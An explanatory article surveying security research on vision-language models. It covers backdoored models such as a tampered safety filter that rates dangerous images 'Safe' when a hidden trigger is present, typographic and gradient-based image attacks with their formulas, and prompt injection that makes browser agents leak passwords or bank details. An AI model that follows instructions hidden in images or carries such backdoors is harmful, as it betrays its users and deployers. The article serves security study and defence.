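# Security risks of deploying vision-language models without model inspection or input-channel protection

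## What are vision-language models, and what would inspecting them or protecting their inputs involve?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, given a photograph of a receipt and a question about the total, it outputs the amount. Other software can turn its output into a mouse click, a database entry or the movement of a robot arm. Companies now use VLMs to operate web browsers, screen uploaded pictures, transcribe scanned documents and guide machines.

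This wider use raises two security worries. Someone may have tampered with the model before its deployer obtained it, and someone may show it an image designed to mislead it. Critics argue that many deployers guard against neither. The safeguards needed depend on how the model processes an image.

### From pixels to action

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer.

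The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Google models with public weights, gives a small worked example. Software first resizes the picture, here to 96 by 192 pixels, and cuts it into 72 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and each vector can draw on every other patch in the picture. A pooling step then merges each block of three by three patches into one, which leaves eight vectors. These are the visual tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one.)

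Real images get more than eight visual tokens. Gemma's developers allow the maximum to be set between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image. Under their resizing rule, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot becomes 66 tokens at the lowest setting and 1,100 at the highest. Because of this resizing, a security filter that checks the original file is checking a different image from the one the encoder receives.

Other models pass images to the language model differently. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, and further connectors add image features directly to the first three layers of the language model. One Gemma 4 variant replaces the separate 550-million-parameter encoder with a single matrix of 35 million parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that turns images into codes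 from an extended vocabulary, so that a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 additional tokens. Checking a model for tampering requires knowing which of these components it contains, but developers do not always publish this. Google, for example, does not disclose the architecture of its Gemini models, as *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes.

However the image is encoded, the language model receives one sequence of visual and text tokens and produces an answer from it one token at a time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Chang, Kanhere and colleagues, 2026) writes this as *y* = *f*(*x*, *q*), where *x* is the image, *q* the user's instruction and *y* the output. A second step, *a* = π(*y*), turns the output into an action, where π is the planner or tool-running software around the model. Gemma 4's output, for example, may contain a request to call a function, which the application,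 not the model, extracts and runs. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, so there is much less software between *y* and *a*.

### Who wrote which part?

Developers put markers into the sequence. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, a page for programmers, lists markers that open and close a turn, identify it as the system's, the user's or the model's, and show where an image begins and ends. None of them records who wrote the words inside the image. In Google's own example, the image sits within the user's turn, so if a user uploads a screenshot of an email and asks for a summary, the email sender's words are also in the user's turn.

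Models also follow role markers loosely. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role marker surrounded a passage. When they applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening, style affected the scores more than the markers did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. The experiment used only text, so it is indirect evidence about images, but it gives reason to doubt that a better label around an image would be enough. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models do not inherently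 distinguish data from instructions, because they only predict the next token.

However, there is some evidence that VLMs give instructions in images less weight than typed ones, sometimes far less. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs pairs of incompatible instructions, one typed and one written in an image, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. The models followed the image instruction almost every time when it appeared alone, but when both were present they favoured the typed one, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and of 300 for Kimi-K2.6. An instruction's arrival in an image doesn't show who wrote it, though, since a user's handwritten note and a stranger's poster come through the same camera. Further training on harmless instructions in image form also weakened the preference for typed ones, and developers have reasons to do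 such training because users sometimes put their requests in pictures. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a training set of 7,192 examples in which the user's request appears only as words in an image.

In its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI directed them to treat instructions inside multimodal data as information rather than commands by default, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A model may learn this rule well or badly, and the input sequence itself does not enforce it.

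### Two safeguards and two cases

Model inspection means checking a model's weights, code, origin and behaviour for tampering, before and during use. It could involve confirming that the files match the named developer's release, reading the code that comes with them, searching the weights for odd structures, and running tests designed to provoke hidden behaviour.

Input-channel protection covers measures that authenticate, filter or transform images before a model acts on them, or that limit the actions those images can trigger. A robot might accept frames only from an authenticated camera. A web service might recompress uploaded images or search them for embedded commands. An assistant might need its user's approval before spending money. David C puts the most weight on limiting actions, and relays the rule that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop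 to that party's.

A job candidate could attack a recruiter's AI assistant without tampering with its model. The candidate could submit a scanned CV containing, in faint type, an instruction to approve the application. This is visual prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an image so that the model follows them instead of its user. The candidate could instead use an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change to the pixels that alters the model's output while people notice little or nothing. Model inspection would not reveal either attack because the model is unaltered, so protection has to be applied to the input channel.

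A photo-sharing site might download a model to screen uploads without knowing that someone has altered it. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, built such models, including an altered version of ShieldGemma 2, which flags dangerous images. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.67 on one benchmark of unsafe images before the change and 0.67 or 0.68 after it. But when an image carried a pattern too faint to see, the altered version rated dangerous content "Safe". Hidden behaviour of this kind is a backdoor, and the pattern, object or text that activates it is the trigger. Inspection is the safeguard aimed at this case, because a filter that looks for written commands would find none in the image.

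Dabholkar and colleagues define a backdoor by two conditions. If *f* is the original model and *f*\* the tampered one, then *f*\*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for every ordinary input *x*, but when an input contains the trigger, the output of *f*\* falls within a set the attacker has chosen. The first condition means the backdoor stays inactive until a trigger arrives, and the second holds only because someone changed the model. A backdoor therefore needs both a tampered model and an input channel that lets the trigger through, so in principle either inspecting the model or protecting its inputs can stop it.

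Protecting a model's inputs is harder than it sounds. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM so that visible icons and short texts triggered a hidden behaviour, and the triggers still worked in more than nine out of ten trials after compression, rotation or a change of lighting. Near-copies of the icon also set off the behaviour in about 99% of trials, a fault the researchers call trigger leakage, so an innocent look-alike could trigger it without an attacker's involvement. Limits on what the model's output can cause apply whether or not anyone has recognised the image as hostile.

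### What attackers can touch, and what they know

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by when in the model's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists the capabilities as control over the training data, the model or the source code, and the ability to send the model queries. The job candidate above doesn't control the data, the model or the code. Someone who uploads a doctored model to a public hub controls that copy, and so does an insider at the company that runs it.

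Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has the model's parameters, its architecture and its gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the architecture is public but the weights are not. According to *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), black-box attackers can use two methods. They can query the target repeatedly and adjust the attack, or they can build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. Public weights make a substitute easy to get, since anyone can download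 a model such as Gemma 4 and have white-box access to it.

Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but they count successes differently. Suppose a screening model wrongly passes 30 of 100 dangerous images without a trigger, and 90, including those 30, with one. Chang and colleagues count every test item on which the triggered system does what the attacker wants, which gives 90%. Dabholkar and colleagues count only cases in which the trigger changes the model's behaviour, which gives 60 of the 70 images the model blocked without the trigger, or 86%. On one of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues count a success whenever the model calls the attacker's chosen function, even with the wrong details filled in, so some of their successes would have done no damage.

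An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the attacker's effort as on the formula used to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model receives it. The defence does not protect against attacks that begin as images. With it in place, seven fixed attack texts succeeded in 0% of attempts against GPT-5.4 mini on that same benchmark, while adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the defence, succeeded in 17.8%.

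### Three places where this matters

The web assistants discussed here are computer-use agents, which read screenshots and operate a computer by mouse, keyboard or commands. Anyone who writes something that appears on the screen controls some of the pixels the assistant reads. Zhang and colleagues name email senders, web page authors and collaborators on shared documents, none of whom needs access to the model. In response, the assistant can do much of what its user can do in the same session, such as send a message, place an order or copy a file.

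Services that accept pictures are exposed to a narrower set of people, but they invite those people to submit images. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) mentions document processing, customer support and assistants that handle employees' screenshots. The uploader may not have created the image, since people forward pictures they got from elsewhere. Typically the uploader chooses the image, the deployer fixes the text prompt, and the model returns a label, a transcript or a summary. These outputs can cause harm when other software acts on them without human review, such as by publishing the post, filing the transcript or releasing the personal data.

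A robot's input channel is whatever its camera can see, so a passer-by can tamper with it by holding up a sign or leaving a sticker on a wall. An intruder with access to the camera or its connection can replace the image. The model outputs a plan or, if it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), the movement itself, which can't be taken back once the robot has made it.

### The argument, premise by premise

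The case against deploying VLMs in these settings without either safeguard runs as follows.

1. Images can act as instructions. Through legible words or through changes that people do not notice, pixels alone can determine what a VLM says or does.
2. Outsiders can supply the images. People whom neither the user nor the deployer has reason to trust can place pixels where the model will process them.
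3. Attackers can alter a model without ordinary tests showing it. This premise brings in backdoors; the other four already cover a hostile image shown to an untouched model.
4. Deployers seldom inspect the model or protect the channel. This is a claim about what companies do, so experiments on models cannot establish it.
5. The outputs have real effects. They move money, data or machinery, or they feed decisions that do.

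Therefore, the critics conclude, deploying vision-language models in this way is unsafe.

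## How can an image control what a model says or does?

An attacker can control a VLM through an image in two ways. The first is to write instructions in the picture, which the model reads and follows. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but anyone who looks at the picture may notice the words. The second is to compute an adversarial perturbation, a change to the image's pixels that steers the model towards a chosen output. The perturbation is much harder to see, but computing it usually requires the weights of the target model or a similar one.

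### Words the model reads

Researchers call an attack that uses written words in an image typographic injection. It exploits the ability to read text in images, which developers deliberately train so that models can handle things like receipts. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how much the appearance of the words affects the attack. They took 1,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful material, printed each in black on a white image, and sent the images to four models with a typed request to follow the instructions in the picture. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied. The table shows how often each model complied.

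| Text size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Typed, no image | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

The attack success rate rises steeply as the text in the image grows from 6 to 10 pixels, then levels off once the model can read the words. The relevant size is that of the text in the image the encoder receives. Services resize uploads differently, so the same small print may work against one service and fail against another.

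Halving the text's contrast had little effect. It changed the success rates by about three percentage points at most, while two runs of the same unaltered 20-pixel images differed by up to five. Text at half contrast is still easy for a person to read, so the test doesn't show how models handle text too faint for people to notice. Tilting the text by 30 degrees cut Mistral's rate from 74.5% to 37.7% and roughly halved Claude's, but left GPT-4o's unchanged. Under heavy blur, Claude complied with 0.7% of the prompts and Mistral with 26.7%.

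Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a number that would predict these results. An embedding model turns a text or an image into a vector, called an embedding, and is trained to put texts and images with similar meanings close together. For each prompt *p* and its picture *I*, the researchers computed the distance

*d*(*p*, *I*) = ‖ *v*(*I*)/‖*v*(*I*)‖ − *t*(*p*)/‖*t*(*p*)‖ ‖,

where *v* is the embedding model's image encoder and *t* its text encoder. Dividing each vector by its own length leaves only its direction, so *d* runs from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones. With one of the two embedding models they used, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. Across the twelve font sizes, a smaller distance went with a higher success rate, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93.

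These correlations are based on only twelve averages, and much of the pattern comes from print too small to read. The distance seems to indicate whether a model can read the words, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will obey them. At 20 pixels, all four models received the same pictures, at the same distances, yet GPT-4o complied with 7.7% of them and Mistral with 73.8%. The prompts with the smallest average distance, 1.07, never succeeded as images against GPT-4o, while another group with an average of 1.12 succeeded 38.4% of the time.

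The experiment also differs from the case that worries critics, because the typed request told the models to follow the picture, so nobody's instructions were overridden. The three commercial models also ran with their guardrails off. In a summary of the study for Cisco, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues explain that they counted an answer as a success if it contained any useful harmful detail, even if it was full of warnings. The figures therefore measure how readily a model carries out a harmful request in written form. Putting the request in a picture did not raise the overall success rate for any of the four models, although earlier work had suggested that this helps such requests get past a model's safety training.

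Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, tested a case closer to real injection. As a baseline for their own attack, they wrote an instruction into pictures while the user asked only for a description of the picture and its text. Six open models did what the attacker wanted in 1.6% of cases on average. Most of the models date from 2023 and may not have read the text well, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

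### Changes computed from the model

An attacker who has the model's weights can search for a perturbation directly. In its simplest form, the search solves this problem:

minimise −log *p*(*y*\* | *x* + δ, *q*) over δ, with |δ*ᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i*.

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. δ is the list of changes to those numbers, so *x* + δ is the image the model receives. *q* is the user's typed prompt, and *y*\* is the output the attacker wants. *p*(*y*\* | *x* + δ, *q*) is the probability that the model produces *y*\* from that image and prompt. ε is the most that any single value may change.

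A VLM writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to work with:

−log *p*(*y*\* | *x* + δ, *q*) = −Σ*ⱼ* log *p*(*y*\**ⱼ* | *x* + δ, *q*, *y*\*₁, …, *y*\**ⱼ*₋₁).

The sum is zero when the model is certain to produce *y*\* and grows as *y*\* becomes less likely. A long target is likely only if each of its tokens is very likely. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.99, the full output has a probability of about 0.90, but at 0.5 per token it drops to about 0.001.

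The attack program starts from the ordinary image and computes the gradient of this sum. It then changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the sum and reduces any change larger than ε to ε. It repeats these steps, often thousands of times.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to 16. In a mid-grey pixel, where red, green and blue are all 128, each value could become anything from 112 to 144. A person would struggle to notice this change in one pixel. But the limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once, and an image of 448 by 448 pixels has 602,112 values.

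Images suit an attacker's search for adversarial inputs better than text does, because pixel values can change in tiny steps while words can only be replaced whole. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, compared random noise in the image with synonyms in the prompt and found the noise shifted the model's output probabilities more. This evidence is only suggestive, because there is some choice in how to match an amount of noise to an amount of synonym replacement.

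### Image hijacks

Experiments from 2023 showed how much control the method gives. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that combines a vision encoder with a language model from Meta. An attacker rarely knows what the user will type, so the researchers added up the objective over a large set of prompts:

minimise Σ*q* −log *p*(*y*\*(*q*) | *x* + δ, *q*) over δ.

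The result is one image meant to work with any prompt. The target output *y*\*(*q*) can depend on the prompt *q*, so the attacker can also aim for an output that copies the user's words.

In one test, images were designed to make LLaVA print a fixed sentence sending the user to a malicious website. On 1,000 prompts that were not used to create the images, LLaVA printed the exact sentence 99% of the time at ε = 16/255 and 94% at 4/255, but never at 2/255. In another test, the model wrote a command to email the user's text to the attacker 90% of the time at 16/255. The assistant with email access was hypothetical, so the researchers checked the text of the command and no software carried it out. In a third test, an image raised the rate at which LLaVA complied with harmful requests from 4% to 92%.

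Making a model treat a false claim as true proved harder. Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, including questions about nearby rivers and landmarks. Only 10% of the answers were consistent with that location at ε = 16/255, compared with 85% when changes to the image were unlimited.

An attacker who controlled only one picture on a web page would have to confine the changes to a patch of the image. In tests, a square patch covering 7% of the image made the model output the fixed sentence 95% of the time when the patch always sat in the same place. When its position varied, the patch had to cover about half the image to do as well.

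### Later attacks

Wang and colleagues extended this kind of control to four open models with an attack called VMA. The standard search had failed on LLaVA with randomly chosen prompts and images. VMA replaces the step that cuts back large image changes with a smooth function that keeps them within the limit, and it uses an optimiser that averages gradients over time. Across 500 combinations of prompt, image and target sentence, about 90% of the attacks produced the target sentence.

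Some of these attacks make a model refuse questions or keep writing, rather than say something the attacker chose. With ε = 4/255, VMA made each model refuse at least 88% of ordinary questions, which most of the models answered when the image was clean. It could also suppress the token that ends a model's answer, so the model kept writing, often up to a cap of 10,000 tokens. This raised average running time more than 200-fold, which could tie up a paid service without stealing or falsifying anything.

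Yang and colleagues' attack, CrossMPI, aims at the model's understanding of the question. In one test the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the altered picture should make the model answer as if the user had asked which animal it shows, with a sheep as the answer. To get there, the researchers add a second term to the objective,

‖ *H*(*x* + δ, *q*) − *H*(*x*\*, *q*\*) ‖²,

where *H* is the model's internal state in selected layers and *x*\* and *q*\* are the picture and question the attacker would like it to process. Minimising this term makes the model's internal state resemble the one it would have if it were looking at a sheep and answering a question about animals. The researchers argue that the middle layers, where picture and question combine, are the best target. In their own comparison on one model, however, middle layers gave 90.2% success, early layers 89.2% and final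 layers 87.3%, so the choice matters less than their explanation implies. The attack also requires the attacker to know the user's prompt in advance, a limitation they acknowledge.

An attacker can also ignore the language model altogether. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, search for changes that bring the vision encoder's output for one picture close to its output for another:

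minimise ‖ *v*(*x* + δ) − *v*(*x*′) ‖² over δ,

where *v* is now the VLM's own vision encoder and *x*′ is the picture the attacker wants the model to "see". In one example, a VLM described a military tank as an ambulance. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested, so the search is cheap. On one of them it took about 100 seconds, while a search through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

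The attack's success rate depended heavily on its goal. When any wrong description counted as success, the attack worked 93% to 99.8% of the time, even at the smallest limit tested (about 13/255). When the model had to describe a particular other picture, chosen at random, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% for Granite-Vision. The largest limit tested was 51/255, and a person may well notice changes of that size. This kind of encoder attack changes how the model interprets the picture but doesn't by itself deliver an instruction. Bailey and colleagues had tried to move an image's embedding towards that of a written command, but couldn't get it close enough to affect the model's behaviour.

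### What counts as success

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measures how far apart these goals are by checking whether each attack changed the model's answer and whether anything the attacker wanted appeared in it.

They combined two published methods. They first optimised a single image to make a group of two, three or four open models answer any question with a chosen phrase. Such an image doesn't look like a photograph, so a user would be suspicious of it. A ready-made network called AnyAttack then turned the image into a faint pattern that they could add to ordinary pictures at ε = 16/255. They used seven phrases, seven pictures and fifteen harmless questions. The three group sizes gave nine combinations of model and group, for a total of 7 × 7 × 15 × 9 = 6,615 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer to the clean picture and one to the altered picture.

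The altered picture disturbed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, where a disturbed answer is one whose text is less than 85% similar to the clean answer. A judge model found a substantial or complete change of content in 46.6% of pairs. Some trace of the attacker's content appeared in 50 pairs (0.756%), and the target phrase appeared verbatim or nearly so in two (0.030%). Disturbed answers were about 88 times as common as answers with any trace of the attacker's content.

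Most of the 50 hits are weak. In 31, the judge found only a fragment related to the theme, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was a claim about a rigged election. Another 17 contained the same kind of content as the target. For instance, one model listed account and bank details on a shipping bill when the attacker's phrase asked for a card number.

In Liu and Lao's example of a model repeating the attacker's text verbatim, the model was asked to extract the text from a screenshot of computer code. It instead described a web browser and printed the attacker's address, www.example.com. That is the internet's standard placeholder address, so a model that could no longer interpret the image might have printed it anyway.

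BLIP-2, one of the four models, distorts the totals because it supplied 2,205 of the pairs, a third of the total, and none of its answers changed. Liu and Lao suggest that its design may filter out the perturbation, because it compresses each image into a small number of vectors before passing them to the language model. But they also report that BLIP-2 repeated the question for both clean and altered pictures, so its answers could hardly have shown a change. Yang and colleagues succeeded against a version of BLIP-2 in 81% to 96% of cases at the same ε. Excluding BLIP-2 raises the VisInject figures to 99.5% disturbed, 1.1% with any trace of the attacker's content and 0.05% verbatim, but doesn't change the ratio between disturbance and injection.

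The low injection rate is specific to this attack. At the same ε, Bailey and colleagues forced an exact sentence 99% of the time by optimising the picture given to the model. Liu and Lao optimised one picture and then passed it through a network that had no information about their target phrase, and they think this step erased much of the wording. All four of their models had fewer than four billion parameters. They checked the judge against "human" labels that came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7.

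The disturbance figure also needs caution because none of the pairs included random noise of equal strength as a control. Some of the disturbance may therefore come from degraded pictures in general. The reported signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical change of 14 steps out of the permitted 16, so the pattern alters most of the picture by nearly the maximum.

The distinction between disturbing a model's output and controlling it matters when reading other studies. Wang and colleagues report high success rates for making a model perform one task in place of another, such as captioning instead of classification. But their judge counted 81% of Phi-3's answers on that test as successes even when the images had no perturbation, because a caption and a classification often contain much the same information. At ε = 16/255 the rate was 97.6%, so the attack added about 16 percentage points. Disturbing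 the output can be enough to make a medical or driving system fail badly, but an attacker who wants an assistant to send money to a certain account needs the exact account number in the output.

### Do these images work on models the attacker cannot open?

Apart from Yang and colleagues' figures, every result so far for computed changes comes from a model whose weights the attacker had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading commercial models private, so an attacker who optimises an image with gradients has to do it on an open model and rely on the image also working on the commercial one. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

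In early tests, images optimised against some models rarely controlled others. Bailey and colleagues optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It made those models output the chosen sentence in 99.8% and 80.6% of cases respectively, but never worked on BLIP-2, which had not been used to optimise it. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a much larger test, on more than 40 open models, of images meant to make them comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to build them but hardly at all on others, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. They transferred partially only between very similar models, such as two training stages of the same model. Wang and colleagues concede that VMA also transfers poorly between different designs.

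*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for why image jailbreaks transfer between models less readily than text jailbreaks. Text attacks work on words, which every model receives in the same form. An image reaches the language model as vectors, and two separately trained models need not represent the same thing with the same vectors, so an image pattern that exploits one model may not work on another. As evidence, the study reports that text jailbreaks could transfer between 16 related VLMs, whereas earlier work on the same family had found little or no transfer of image jailbreaks.

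More recent studies report attack images that transfer between models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier images failed to transfer because the search had overfitted to a single model. Their method, UltraBreak, transforms the image during the search and rewards outputs with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. They report strong transfer across models and harmful requests. Yang and colleagues report that CrossMPI succeeded 66.4% of the time on models it had not been optimised on.

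Results varied widely around that average. CrossMPI often exceeded 80% on InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA, which are closely related to one another and to the MiniGPT-4 models the researchers used to build most of the images. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model from a different line, it reached between 12.8% and 29.4%, even with images built on that model's predecessor. For each target, the researchers also report the result from the source model that worked best, which a real attacker would have to guess. Their main tests include no closed commercial model.

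The goals also differed. Bailey and colleagues required an exact sentence, while Yang and colleagues targeted only a sheep, a cat or a phone. Bailey and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, including one on Google's Bard chatbot, whose images did transfer to models whose internals the attackers could not access. Both studies made the model misidentify what the picture showed, and neither tried to hide an instruction in it. A misleading picture probably transfers more easily because models trained on similar photographs learn similar representations of a sheep, but don't learn similar links between a pattern of pixels and a particular sentence.

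Some reported success rates come from attacks that also use other methods, so they don't show how much the hidden pixel changes contributed. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to turn a malicious instruction into a picture, then altered an ordinary image so that several open vision encoders would treat it like that picture. They report success rates at least 26.4% higher than those of earlier methods against agents whose internals the attacker couldn't see. But the attack also changes the user's typed prompt and plants instructions in documents the agent consults. Liu and Lao cite a 2024 attack, HADES, that reached 71.6% against Google's closed Gemini Pro Vision, but it combined pixel changes with written words and harmful generated images.

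Liu and Lao report only one trial of their own on a closed model. They uploaded their most successful image, the altered code screenshot, to GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o remarked on the distortion, read the code correctly and did not print the attacker's address. They kept no transcript, and one failure is little evidence of how often such an attack would fail. For closed models, the evidence that hidden changes can make them misread an image is stronger than the evidence that such changes can deliver a chosen command.

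An attack image needs to transfer from one model to another only when the attacker can't get the target model's weights. As Zini and colleagues point out, attackers can prepare an image on their own copy of an open model and send it to any service that uses that model.

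## What can a web page do to an assistant that reads the screen?

An attacker can often misdirect a computer-use agent by putting text on a web page, without computing any pixel changes, because the agent has to read the words on the screen to do its job.

### From the page to the click

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy the cheapest glasses on a shopping site. The assistant's software opens the site, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished.

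Suppose one of those screenshots includes a pop-up that asks for the user's bank details and suggests looking for them in the user's files. If the model doesn't recognise that this request comes from the page and not from the user, it uses the next few cycles to find the file, read it, type the details into a form and submit them. In *VPI-BENCH*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests around attacks of this kind. They point out that the attacker doesn't need to know what the user asked for, and can leave the same text in many adverts, messages and emails until an assistant comes across it.

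Anthropic, which offers a browser assistant, considers every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script loaded by a page a possible route for an attack. The assistant usually works in a browser where the user is already logged in to other sites, so an attacker who controls the assistant can reach those sites without a password. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Willison, attackers might try to bias the assistant's opinion while it shops or, more seriously, make it leak private email or credentials. Biased shopping advice may be harder to notice than a leak, because the user asked for a recommendation.

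### Why the usual web protections miss it

A browser receives a web page as HTML, which contains the page's text as characters, along with separate image files. A filter can search the HTML for phrases that look like commands and discard text that the page's styling makes invisible. But if an attacker puts the words inside a picture, the HTML contains only a reference to the image file, so a text filter has no words to search. To catch them, the filter would have to read pictures at least as well as the model does.

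Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading data from another, so a script on a malicious page can't open the user's webmail in the background and copy the messages. But the policy doesn't stop an assistant from opening the webmail as the user would, reading a message on the screen, going back to the malicious page and typing in what it read. The user is allowed to do each of these things, so the browser doesn't block them.

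The browser company Brave demonstrated this route on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. According to a summary in Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, a Reddit post with hidden instructions led the assistant to fetch a one-time password from Gmail and disclose it. Those instructions were page text, which a filter could at least have examined.

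### Comet and Fellou

Brave then found a way to attack Comet through its screenshot feature, which lets users capture a web page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how Chaikin placed instructions in an image, in lettering so close in colour to its background that a person would hardly notice it. When the user captured the page, Comet passed the hidden instructions to the model without separating them from the user's question, and the model used its browser tools to carry them out.

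Comet's code isn't public, so Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether the model had read the image itself or had received text extracted by a separate text-recognition program. This matters for defence because a filter could check extracted text before the model receives it, but would have no text to check if the model reads the image directly.

Fellou, another browser with an assistant, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones in the content of an ordinary page. The user only had to ask it to open the attacker's website, because Fellou sent the page's content to the model even when the user hadn't asked for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib give no success rate for either browser, so their findings show that the attacks were possible but not how reliably they worked.

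Brave reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August 2025 and the Comet screenshot flaw on 1 October. It told Perplexity on 2 October that it intended to publish, and published both findings on 21 October. Its timeline lists no reply or fix from either company. Perplexity did respond to the earlier Reddit finding. Particle.news reports that the company said it had fixed that flaw and knew of no compromised data, but that Brave retested the attack weeks after the claimed fix and found it still worked.

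Brave has a commercial interest in the subject because it is developing its own assistant to browse and complete transactions for users, as Chaikin and Sahib say in *Agentic Browser Security*. But the problem also affected a large competitor. ITPro reports that researchers found several serious flaws in OpenAI's Atlas browser within days of its launch, including one that allowed prompt injection, and that Gartner analysts advised companies to ban AI browsers.

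### How often do the attacks work?

To measure success rates, Cao and colleagues built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. They made 306 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user task with a malicious instruction. They placed the instruction in a pop-up on the Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News pages, in a chat message on Messenger, and in an email on the email service. In about a quarter of the cases, the instruction was meant to cause an unauthorised action, such as altering a file. In a fifth, it was meant to leak private information, and in the rest, it was meant to do both.

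The researchers tested eight agents. Two were computer-use agents that ran on Anthropic's software and could access files and the command line as well as the web. The other six were browser agents, which could act only on web pages. An attack counted as attempted if the agent began the malicious task and as completed if the agent finished the task. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions. The table gives the percentage of attacks attempted, then the percentage completed, each averaged over three runs.

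| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
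| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
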